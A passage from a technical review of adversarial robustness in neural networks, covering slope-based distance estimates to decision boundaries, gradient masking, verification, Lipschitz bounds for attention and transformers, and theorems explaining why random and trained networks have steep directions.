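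Measurements in *Neural Expansion* suggest that training pushes real networks towards this arrangement. The researchers measured how far they could move from an image along each singular direction of an MNIST network's Jacobian before the predicted class changed. After one pass through the training data, the distance was about 7 in nearly every direction. After 50 passes, the average had risen to about 11.5, but the distances had shrunk along the steepest directions and grown along the flat ones.

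The class regions are also wide around the straight lines that connect images of the same class. In a convolutional MNIST network, *Neural Expansion* tested lines from a training image to a test image along which the prediction stayed the same. At five points on each line, the researchers measured the distance to a change in prediction in 20 random perpendicular directions. The median distance was 1.39 times the length of the line. There could still be a much closer boundary in some other direction, because random directions usually miss those in which the network's output changes fastest.

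Salvatore and colleagues go further and propose that the size of these regions causes adversarial examples. They argue that if a class's region fills nearly all of image space, any image must be close to it. They support this with a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes a term (D − d)/6, because the image is generally displaced from the ellipsoid along each of the D − d dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. For D = 3,072, this term falls from about 512 when d is small to 2 when d is 3,060.

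If the argument is right, more robust networks should have smaller counts, and their class regions should be further from a typical image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, reaching about 250 in the most robust networks. The squared distance from a noise image to the class region rose from nearly zero to about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random images. Distances from natural images also rose, and the trends on ImageNet were similar.

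These correlations are clear, but there are several reasons to doubt that the number of dimensions is the cause. The participation ratio measures how evenly a region extends in different directions and ignores its size. Halving a region's width in every direction leaves the ratio unchanged but divides the volume by 2^3,072. A participation ratio of 3,060 therefore doesn't show that the region fills image space.

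The sampling method also makes the count depend on the distance to the region. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is so sensitive that a tiny change makes it confidently classify noise as a cat, the sampled images are almost identical to the noise they started from, and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. For a robust network, each noise image has to change a lot, so the network has more influence on the result. The short distance to the region may therefore cause the high count, rather than the other way around.

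The confidence threshold may also contribute. Standard networks often assign a probability of at least 95% to the correct class of a test image, whereas robust ones typically assign 60 to 70%. A 90% threshold is therefore unusually high for a robust network, and the set of images that meet it may be narrower than for a standard network.

A network can be considerably robust without having a low count. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, but its counts ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the sampled images still looked like noise. The clearest change appeared in a network with a robust accuracy of 71%. Its counts were 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and people could recognise the animals in images that had started as random noise.

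## What slopes at data points leave out

Slopes at data points can give a wrong estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, and they can leave out steeper regions where nobody has tested the network.

### Confident predictions look flat

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes and a logit margin of m, the top class gets probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The slope of this probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the margin.

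Suppose the margin at an image is 10 and falls by 20 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. If that rate stays constant, the boundary is 10/20 = 0.5 away. But the probability p is 0.99995, so p(1 − p) is about 0.000045 and the slope of p is only about 20 × 0.000045 = 0.0009. Extrapolating from that slope would put the boundary about 550 away. The next table shows the probability along the path.

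| Distance moved | Logit margin | Probability of the top class | Slope of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 5 |

The slope of the probability rises more than 5,000-fold over half a unit of distance, although the slope of the margin never changes. This effect is called saturation.

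Saturation also distorts averages over a dataset. If the margin has a slope of 20 at each of 1,000 images, and 999 of them have a margin of 10 while one lies on the boundary, that one image contributes about 85% of the average slope of the probability. Such an average mostly reflects how many images the classifier is unsure about.

Errors in the other direction are limited. Luo and colleagues prove that the slope of softmax is never more than 1/2, correcting earlier papers that gave a limit of 1, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves the same constant for a whole family of norms. The spectral norm of the probabilities' Jacobian is therefore at most half that of the logits' Jacobian. If the probabilities are steep, the logits must be steep too, but when the probabilities are flat, the logits can be either steep or flat.

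### Rescaling the logits

Using the logits avoids saturation, but their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant multiplies their Jacobian norms by that constant without changing any predicted label. The table shows this for the same image.

| Logits multiplied by | Logit margin | Slope of the margin | Distance to the boundary | Slope of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
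| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.00000008 |

These four classifiers are equally easy to attack, even though the slope of the margin varies 200-fold between them and the slope of the probability first rises and then falls sharply.

A small Lipschitz constant therefore means little on its own. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that dividing any classifier's logits by its Lipschitz constant L reduces the constant to 1. A large margin also means little on its own. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare an ordinary image network with one whose Lipschitz constant is limited. They point out that the ordinary network can have a much larger margin at an image, even though a much smaller change to the image can reduce that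 margin to zero.

Dividing the margin by its slope cancels the scale. For a classifier with several classes, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, use the estimate

distance ≈ minimum over rival classes k of (z_top − z_k) / ‖∇z_top − ∇z_k‖,

where z_k is the logit of class k and ∇z_k is its gradient. The minimum is needed because the runner-up is not always the class with the nearest boundary. If the top class leads the runner-up by 1 with a slope of 2, that boundary is about 0.5 away. If it leads the third class by 3 with a slope of 10, the boundary with the third class is only 0.3 away.

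Rescaling also complicates comparisons between stages of training. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small network with 256 units per layer and found that the largest slope at any training point grew 63-fold. Once the labels are right, cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the logits grow, so some of this growth could be rescaling that leaves the boundary in place. Rescaling is unlikely to be the only cause, since slopes also grew under a squared-error loss, which does not keep falling as the logits grow.

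### How the slope changes on the way to the boundary

Dividing the margin by the slope at the image gives the exact distance to the boundary only if the slope stays the same along the shortest path there. In general, the distance is the margin divided by the average rate at which the margin falls along that path, and the slope at the image is only the first value in that average.

How wrong the estimate can be depends on the curvature of the margin, which is the rate at which its gradient changes with distance. (Fawzi and colleagues' condition concerns the curvature of the boundary, which is a different quantity.) Suppose that the margin is m and its slope is s at the image, and that the gradient changes by at most c per unit of distance. After a step of length r, the margin is then at least m − sr − cr²/2, so

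distance ≥ (√(s² + 2cm) − s)/c.

Moving straight along the gradient lowers the margin to at most m − sr + cr²/2. If s² is at least 2cm, this gives an upper limit as well:

distance ≤ (s − √(s² − 2cm))/c.

With a margin of 10 and a slope of 20, the limits are as follows.

| Curvature c at most | Distance at least | Distance at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
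| 20 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.37 | no limit |

The estimate of 0.5 is reliable when the curvature is low. When the curvature is high, the boundary can be close even if the slope at the image is small. For example, with a margin of 10, a slope of 1 and a curvature of up to 100, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is 10, but the actual distance could be as little as 0.44.

In a ReLU network, the slope is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the edges, so it matters how many edges lie nearby. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, call a unit unstable if its input could be either positive or negative for some perturbation within the allowed size. If no unit is unstable, the whole network is linear over the region of allowed perturbations, and its Jacobian is the same throughout that region as at the image.

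Removing some of the bends is therefore one way to make slopes at data points more trustworthy. Han and Kim replaced the ReLU with a straight line in some of the unstable units of adversarially trained networks, prioritizing those with the most influence on the next layer. After further training, the upper bound on the slope near an image had fallen to about the level of networks trained specifically for certification. Brau and colleagues describe a more radical design, the signed distance classifier. Its score has a gradient of length exactly 1 around the decision boundary, so the score there equals the distance to the boundary.

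Jakubovitz and Giryes measured how much slopes change in practice. They trained MNIST classifiers in four ways and computed the average Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian at the original images and at images altered by DeepFool. This attack repeatedly moves the input to a first-order estimate of the decision boundary.

| Training | Original images | Attacked images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
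| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.188 | 34% |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 | 1% |
| Penalty on the Jacobian | 0.0315 | 0.055 | 75% |
| Both | 0.0301 | 0.0545 | 81% |

Only comparisons within the table are meaningful, because Jacobian norms depend on the units of the input. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides every slope by 255.

For the ordinary network, the slope at the image is a fair guide. If the slope of the margin also rose steadily by 34% on the way, the first-order estimate would be about 17% too long. Measuring slopes only at data points is more misleading in the second row, where adversarial training seems to have had no effect at the original images and the difference shows up only at the attacked ones. The penalty had the opposite pattern, flattening the network most at the original images, where it was applied. The slope then rose by three quarters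 on the way to the attacked images, though it stayed far below that of the ordinary network. The attacked images may lie at different distances from the originals in each row, so the percentages aren't rates of change per unit of distance.

### Masked gradients

A network can have zero slope at its data points and still be easy to fool. Suppose an engineer adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classification. Rounding removes almost any tiny change to a pixel, so the Jacobian is zero at practically every image. But the output jumps whenever a pixel crosses a rounding threshold, and an attacker who changes many pixels by a little more than half a level can still change the label. The gradient is masked, meaning that it no longer points towards the decision boundary, even though the boundary is about as close as before.

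Saturation can mask gradients even in a network with no rounding step. Multiplying the logits in the earlier example by 100 raises the margin to 1,000. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then proportional to e^(−1,000), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. An attack that follows this gradient never moves the input, so the network appears robust. An attack that follows the gradient of the margin still reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.5.

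An attacker can get around the rounding step by computing gradients for the same network without that step and applying the resulting perturbation to the full system. The noise test that Ford and colleagues applied to published defences also exposes masked gradients, because it doesn't use gradients.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. But if an attack finds no error within 0.4, the boundary might still be closer than that. The attack may have started in an unhelpful direction, followed a masked gradient or aimed at the wrong class, as one attack on Ford and colleagues' panda photograph did.

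The same applies to robust accuracy. A better attack can lower the measured figure but never raise it, so published values are upper limits on the share of inputs that no perturbation of the given size can flip. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it withstands known attacks, and others then weaken it with stronger, or sometimes just better-tuned, attacks.

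Proving that no error exists requires a different kind of program, a verifier. It takes a network, an input and a perturbation size, and either proves that the label cannot change or returns no answer. A complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Running one repeatedly, and halving the range of possible distances each time, would locate the boundary as precisely as desired. However, verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Practical verifiers therefore work with simplified versions of the network and often return no answer.

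Researchers therefore usually have to settle for a range, with a certificate giving the lower bound and an attack giving the upper bound. For large networks not trained for certification, the lower bound is usually close to zero because of how researchers bound the slope over many inputs at once.

### From data points to all inputs

Four quantities summarise how steep a network is over more than one input:

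- The **mean over data** is the average spectral norm of the Jacobian at the points of a dataset.
- The **maximum over data** is the largest of those norms.
- The **Lipschitz constant** covers a whole set of inputs, tested or not. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the constant equals the steepest slope anywhere in the set.
- The **product of layer norms** multiplies together the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix, this constant is the matrix's spectral norm, and for ReLU it is 1.

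If the set contains the data, they are always in the same order:

mean over data ≤ maximum over data ≤ Lipschitz constant ≤ product of layer norms.

The Lipschitz constant can be defined over all possible inputs, only realistic ones, or only a small ball around one image. Researchers call the last a local Lipschitz constant, and some also use that name for the spectral norm at a single point, which is the limit as the ball shrinks to that point. Certificates depend on the Lipschitz constant, which is intractable to compute exactly for large networks, although the mean, the maximum and the product can all be computed.

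The mean slope can be far below the maximum. If 999 images have a slope of 1 and one has a slope of 1,000, the mean is about 2. Khromov and Singh therefore warn that averages such as geometric complexity cannot support claims about the Lipschitz constant.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far too high because it combines the worst case of every layer, even when they never occur together. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. Twenty-five such pairs still leave every input unchanged, while the product is about 10¹⁵. The product also doesn't account for ReLU units switching off parts of the network. Generalisation bounds built on layer norms are loose for the same reasons.

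Khromov and Singh compared these quantities on a problem small enough to search thoroughly. They scattered points from three overlapping classes over a square with sides of length 10 and trained a ReLU network until it classified every training point correctly. The largest slope found among a million points spread over the whole square was 144.2. The largest slope at a training point was 135.8, about 6% lower. The product of layer norms was 389.1, about 2.7 times the largest slope found.

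They explain the close match by noting that the network's output changes fastest near the decision boundary, which passes close to training points. If the same holds for larger networks, the largest slope at the data points is a good estimate of the steepest slope in the region where data occur.

A thorough search is infeasible for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Computing the Jacobian at all 1.2 million training images would take about as much computation as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used 200,000. The product of layer norms exceeded the largest slope at these images by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training. A certified distance based on the product would be about 10⁴⁰ times shorter than one based on the largest slope at the images, which is too short to be of practical use.

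To check whether much steeper regions lie between the images, they used the smaller ResNet18. They took the 1,000 training images with the largest slopes and formed a million weighted averages of them. The slopes at these averages were higher than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. In smaller experiments, using adversarially perturbed images or images unlike the training data also raised the maximum only slightly.

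This is good evidence that the network is not vastly steeper at typical inputs near the data than at the data points themselves. It doesn't rule out small, very steep regions, because none of these tests searched directly for the inputs with the largest slope. A million points can cover a two-dimensional region with few gaps, but they leave nearly all of a 150,528-dimensional one unexplored. The maximum slope over the data is a plausible estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but it is only a lower bound, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

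Researchers who want certificates therefore design networks to keep the product small. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, all the singular values are 1, so the product is 1 for any number of layers. Certified image classifiers such as Hu and colleagues' follow this approach. It works for fully connected layers and, with more effort, for convolutions, but not for standard attention.

### Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

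Attention combines information from different positions in a transformer's input, which is a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. Each output of an attention layer is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. The weights come from dot products between tokens, which softmax turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer therefore uses the input both to set the weights and to compute the vectors being averaged.

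Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation can be arbitrarily steep. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the weight of token j in output i is proportional to e^(xᵢxⱼ). If xᵢ is 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the mean of the tokens. With n tokens, the slope of this output with respect to xᵢ is

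variance of the tokens + 1/n.

For the three tokens −R, 0 and R, the slope at the middle token is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 1 when R is 1, 67 when R is 10 and 6,667 when R is 100. The slope grows with R because moving the middle token by 1/R shifts most of the weight to one of the outer tokens, which moves the output by more than half of R. R can be arbitrarily large, so the slope has no finite upper limit. The vision transformer that Khromov and Singh studied therefore has no product of layer norms, so they could report only its slopes at data points.

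Real transformers never receive arbitrarily large inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the missing bound matters little in practice because the set of real inputs is finite. Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector before or after attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that these layers keep the inputs to attention within a fixed radius R that depends only on the network's weights. But Brau and colleagues note that normalisation amplifies changes without limit as the variation between a token's coordinates approaches zero.

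Castin and colleagues prove that when tokens stay within a fixed radius, the slope of attention grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. The √n comes from cases where every position gives nearly all its weight to the same token. Moving that token by 1 then moves all n outputs by about 1, and the combined Euclidean length of these changes is about √n. The growth comes from combining changes across positions, so measuring only the largest change at any one position would remove it in this example. If instead all tokens are identical and the layer averages them, the slope is 1 for any sequence length.

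They also prove that some inputs reach this growth rate, unless the sequence is far longer than an exponential of R². Their measurements on the language models BERT and GPT-2 suggest that real sequences never get that long.

On real text, the slope grew more slowly. Castin and colleagues took passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles and used power iteration to compute the spectral norm of single attention layers. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the slope grew roughly like n^(1/4), so a passage 16 times as long had about twice the slope, compared with four times at the √n rate.

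The researchers then looked for inputs that reach the √n rate. Gradient ascent on the slope worked poorly, so they used the theory to construct sequences by hand, with one token in one place and all the others together in another. The slope at these sequences grew like √n. For BERT, the constructed tokens were about as large as those from real text, but the random GPT-2 needed tokens more than three times as large. In this case, the slopes at data points clearly underestimate how steep a layer can be. However, the constructed sequences are inputs to an attention layer inside the network, and there may be no text that produces them.

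In the trained GPT-2, by contrast, slopes on real text sometimes grew faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed. In this model, the size of the tokens after normalisation appears to vary with passage length, so R changes with n.

### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant. It bases the attention weights on the squared distance between tokens instead of their dot product, and uses the same weight matrix to compute queries and keys. In the three-token example, the outer tokens get an attention weight proportional to e^(−R²), so they hardly affect the middle output when R is large. The bound on the slope still grows slightly faster than √n.

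Another option is to divide the output of standard attention by an upper bound on its slope. Castin and colleagues expect that using a bound that holds for every sequence length would make the layer nearly useless on short sequences. They consider the idea more promising for vision transformers, where the number of tokens is fixed.

In 2025, Newhouse and colleagues limited the spectral norm of language models' weight matrices throughout training. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds a correction to its input, so the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant can double at every layer even if the correction has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They avoided this doubling by using a weighted average of the input and the correction. They also scaled down the dot products in attention and removed the normalisation layers. They measured the size of a perturbation by the root mean square change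 in the coordinates of the token that changed most.

A small model trained on Shakespeare predicted 60% of tokens correctly with a Lipschitz constant below 2. It had a lower loss than a well-known unconstrained model, although the researchers caution that the unconstrained model may not have been carefully tuned. The results were much less favourable for 145-million-parameter models trained on internet text.

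| Model | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Tokens predicted correctly | Largest internal value | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 39.4% | 148,480 | 0.7 billion |
| Tightest limit on the weights | 10 | 21.2% | 14 | 0.7 billion |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 | 0.7 billion |
| Loosest limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 | 2.8 billion |

Matching the unconstrained model's accuracy took four times as much training text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a guarantee. The bound multiplies worst cases across layers, so the true constant may be far lower. Newhouse and colleagues take the model's small internal values as a sign that it operates far from its worst case. But small values don't imply small slopes. For example, with the tokens −10, 0 and 10, no output of the attention layer can exceed 10, yet the slope is 67.

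Even the Lipschitz bound of 10 offers limited protection against changes to the text. The researchers limited each token's vector to a root mean square size of 1, so replacing one token with another can move the input by up to 2, and the bound then allows the output to move by up to 20. The bound is more informative about small changes to the vectors than about swapped words. The constraints also let the models train stably without normalisation, whereas the same architecture failed to train without limits on its weights.

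Most progress in certified image classification has so far come from networks that avoid attention. Hu and colleagues avoid it, citing the difficulty of controlling its Lipschitz constant. Their network instead mixes information between positions by shifting parts of the image representation, which cannot increase distances. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no transformer had been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and that Lipschitz limits on transformers were then better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

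## Why networks have steep directions

The number of input dimensions largely determines how much longer a random step must be than a chosen one, but not how long the chosen step must be. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares two classifiers on d random points in d dimensions, each about √d long and each with its own label. One is a linear network that fits the points, and the other returns the label of the nearest point. Changing the nearest-point classifier's answer takes a chosen step of order √d or a random step of order d. For the network, the chosen step is of order 1 and the random step of order √d. The random step must be longer by a factor of order √d in both cases, but the network is far easier to attack.

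Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and depth separates the singular values, making some directions steep relative to others. These facts explain why a chosen step changes the logits more than a random step of the same length. They don't explain why the slope is so steep that a short chosen step erases the whole logit margin, because neither sets the overall scale.

### Networks with random weights

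Networks have steep directions before any training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with k hidden units and one output, whose sign is the label:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x), summed over ℓ = 1, …, k.

Here ψ is the activation function, each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 at random, and the entries of each w_ℓ are Gaussian with variance 1/d. If the input x has length √d, each w_ℓ · x is a Gaussian variable X with variance 1. The mean square of the output is the mean of ψ(X)², and the mean squared length of the gradient is about the mean of ψ′(X)². Neither depends on d. For ReLU, both are ½, so the output's magnitude and the gradient's length are typically about 0.7, while an input with 3,072 coordinates has length about 55.

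A step along the gradient brings the output f(x) to zero after a distance of about |f(x)| divided by the gradient's length. In a ReLU network without constant terms, f(x) is exactly the dot product of the gradient and x, so this distance is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between them. The gradient of a random network points in a random direction, so the cosine is only about 1/√d in size, where d is the input dimension. For an input of length √d, the distance is therefore of order 1. To first order, its median is 0.67, or 1.2% of the input's length for d = 3,072.

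A random step of that length changes the output only about 1/√d as much. A random step must be about as long as the input to flip the output's sign often. In a very wide two-layer ReLU network, a random step of length √d flips the sign about 23% of the time.

The attack works only if the gradient stays nearly constant over the step. For smooth activations, Bubeck and colleagues show that the matrix of second derivatives has a spectral norm of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Over a step of length r, the gradient therefore changes by at most about r/√d, which is negligible when r is about 1 and comparable to the gradient when r is about √d. They say their theorems theoretically confirm the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear.

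In the ReLU case, Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ would also work. This direction is the same for every input, so an attacker doesn't need the gradient at x. About half the units are active at any input, so the direction is about 45 degrees from the gradient, and the slope along it is about 71% of the slope along the gradient.

### Which random networks the theorems cover

Daniely and Schacham proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. A ReLU unit that outputs zero in effect deletes a column from the next layer's weight matrix. A random matrix with far more columns than rows can lose many columns and still map the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of fixed radius. The slope therefore stays above a constant near the input,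 whichever units switch on or off. The output is at most of order √(log d), so following the gradient for a distance of that order flips the output's sign.

Bubeck and colleagues then allowed wide hidden layers and needed only one gradient step. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to deeper networks. A ReLU network's gradient jumps when units switch on or off, so the proof writes the gradient's change as a sum with one term per layer and bounds how much the switching units in that layer contribute.

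Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limit on width. Theorists often study infinitely wide networks, and the earlier results left open the possibility that extreme width makes a network robust. Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only along the gradient, whereas earlier proofs established it in all directions around the input. The gradient depends on the same random weights as the function, which complicates the proof, so they separate the part of the weights that determines the network's response to x from the rest, which they can redraw independently.

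Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position of an image, which leaves much less independent randomness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* nevertheless proves that one gradient step of constant length flips the sign with a probability of at least 95%. The argument needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

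- The output at x is at most a constant a.
- The gradient at x has a length of at least a constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope then stays above 2C/3 throughout that distance, so following the gradient changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a.

The proof of the second fact uses F, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J of the convolutional layers. Random weights u, each with variance 1/N, combine the N outputs of these layers into the final output. The gradient of the final output is Jᵀu, and its mean squared length over the choice of u is F²/N. To show that F is large, the paper proves that the convolutional layers respond strongly enough to random vectors of +1s and −1s. This lower bound on the average response to random noise gives a lower bound on the steepest slope because a network with a single output has only one sensitive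 direction.

The table summarises the conditions. In each case, the adversarial step is 1/√d times the length of the input, up to constants and slowly growing factors.

| Theorem | Number of layers | Condition on width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | any fixed number | each layer much narrower than the one before | ReLU | many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two | less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also above about d log²d | smooth or ReLU | one gradient step |
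| Bartlett and colleagues | any fixed number | narrowest layer exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | two or more | no upper limit | almost any | one gradient step |
| *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* | any fixed number | little growth from layer to layer | smooth | one gradient step |

Some random networks are not steep. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu give the example of a network whose activation function is zero below 1. If the norm of the input is much smaller than √d, no unit is active and a small perturbation doesn't change the output.

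A network's steepness therefore comes from the usual scaling of its initial weights, not from high dimension alone. This scaling keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out, it is incompatible with small gradients, but much smaller initial weights would make the signal in a deep network fade and prevent training.

### What survives training

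Trained networks are not random, so these theorems do not apply to them directly. In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28, and for most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide stronger evidence that initial slopes matter after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. The largest pictures are eight times as far apart in Euclidean distance as the originals, so a network that averaged the copies would have a slope one eighth as steep. Instead, the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient grew like √d, as it does before training. If the entries are similar in size, this means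 that the Euclidean slope stayed about the same. The networks were equally accurate at every size but gained no robustness from the extra distance. Differences in information cannot explain this, because copying pixels adds none.

As training went on, the gradients shrank on the training pictures but grew on the test pictures. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training data, networks may tend to return to the gradients they had before training.

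If the training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, some initial slopes remain after training. Each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a weighted sum of training inputs, which lies in the same subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. This part never affects the output on training inputs, but an attacker can move an input out of the subspace and exploit the random slopes there. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) concerns this setting. Smaller initial weights would reduce these slopes, as would weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Natural images lie at most approximately in such a subspace, so the argument applies to them only loosely.

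### How gradient training can prefer steep networks

Training can also create steep directions within the span of the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes and nearly perpendicular training inputs of length √d.

For example, suppose we have 1,024 exactly perpendicular inputs in 3,072 dimensions, half in each class. We can build two networks that output the correct label, +1 or −1, for every input. The "separate" network, which follows a construction by Vardi and colleagues, has one unit per input, with a threshold that makes the unit respond only near that input. The "pooled" network has one unit per class, with weights proportional to the sum of all inputs in that class.

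| | Separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 1,024 | 2 |
| Steepest slope at a training input | 0.036 | 0.58 |
| Shortest step that brings the output to zero | 27.7 | 1.7 |
| Half the sum of squared weights | about 1,025 | 0.8 |

The last row shows why gradient training favours networks like the pooled one. Vardi and colleagues consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had shown what happens once the loss is low enough that every training input has the right label. The weights then grow without limit, but their proportions converge to those of a stationary point of this problem:

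minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input xᵢ,

where θ contains all the weights and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. The objective favours a large output margin for a given total size of weights, and it takes no account of distances between inputs. The pooled network meets the constraints with weights whose squares add up to less than a thousandth as much, because each of its units serves 512 inputs. In a linear classifier, maximising this margin also maximises the distance to the boundary. In a two-layer network, the two goals can conflict.

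Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point is vulnerable to a perturbation along the sum of yᵢxᵢ. Subtracting the same vector from any input of the positive class, or adding it to any input of the negative class, changes the network's label for that input. With m training inputs and balanced classes, the vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/m). In the example √(d/m) is 1.7, which equals the distance for the pooled network. The result holds for any width and any starting weights. It also offers an explanation for universal perturbations, and for perturbations that fool several networks at once, because the vector depends only on the training data.

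However, the theorem requires m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)), where q is the largest absolute dot product between two training inputs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the limit would be 1,024 even if all the images were perpendicular. The training set has 50,000 images, and they are far from perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues extend the result to larger datasets if few enough inputs attain the smallest margin. In their experiments, the same perturbation also changed the predicted labels of almost all inputs in datasets much larger than the input dimension.

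*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed the limit on dataset size and proved a similar result for new inputs. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and all points in a cluster share a label. With slightly more than k training examples, gradient flow reaches a network that labels new points accurately, even if the network has far more weights than examples. A perturbation much shorter than √d can still change those labels, although there is another two-layer network whose labels change only under perturbations of order √d. The bias toward small weights thus both prevents overfitting and creates the vulnerability.

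The theorem requires the number of clusters to be small. If the centres are exactly perpendicular in 3,072 dimensions and the noise around each has length about 1, its condition allows at most nine clusters. If the noise is as long as the centres, it allows none. The theorem therefore describes a tendency in very high dimensions and does not directly cover datasets such as CIFAR-10.

Min and Vidal (2024) replied that changing the activation function can reverse the result. They showed that on clustered data of this kind, gradient flow reaches a robust network if the units use a polynomial version of ReLU.

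The size of the perturbation needed to change a network's classification depends on the activation function. Suppose that a network has one unit per cluster and no thresholds, and that half of the k clusters belong to each class. An attacker can raise the input of each of the k/2 opposing units by a small amount ε. With ReLU, the opposing units together contribute kε/2, which outweighs the correct unit's output of about 1 when ε is about 2/k. The perturbation is then only about √(2d/k) long. If each unit squares its response, the opposing units contribute only kε²/2, so ε must be about √(2/k) and the perturbation about √d long, which is as long as the input itself. Squaring shrinks small responses so much that many of them no longer add up to a large one. The vulnerability in these theorems therefore depends on ReLU as well as gradient training.

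### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that much of the steepness comes from the data. They argued that some features in the data help predict the label even though an imperceptible perturbation can change them, and that ordinary training uses these features because they improve accuracy.

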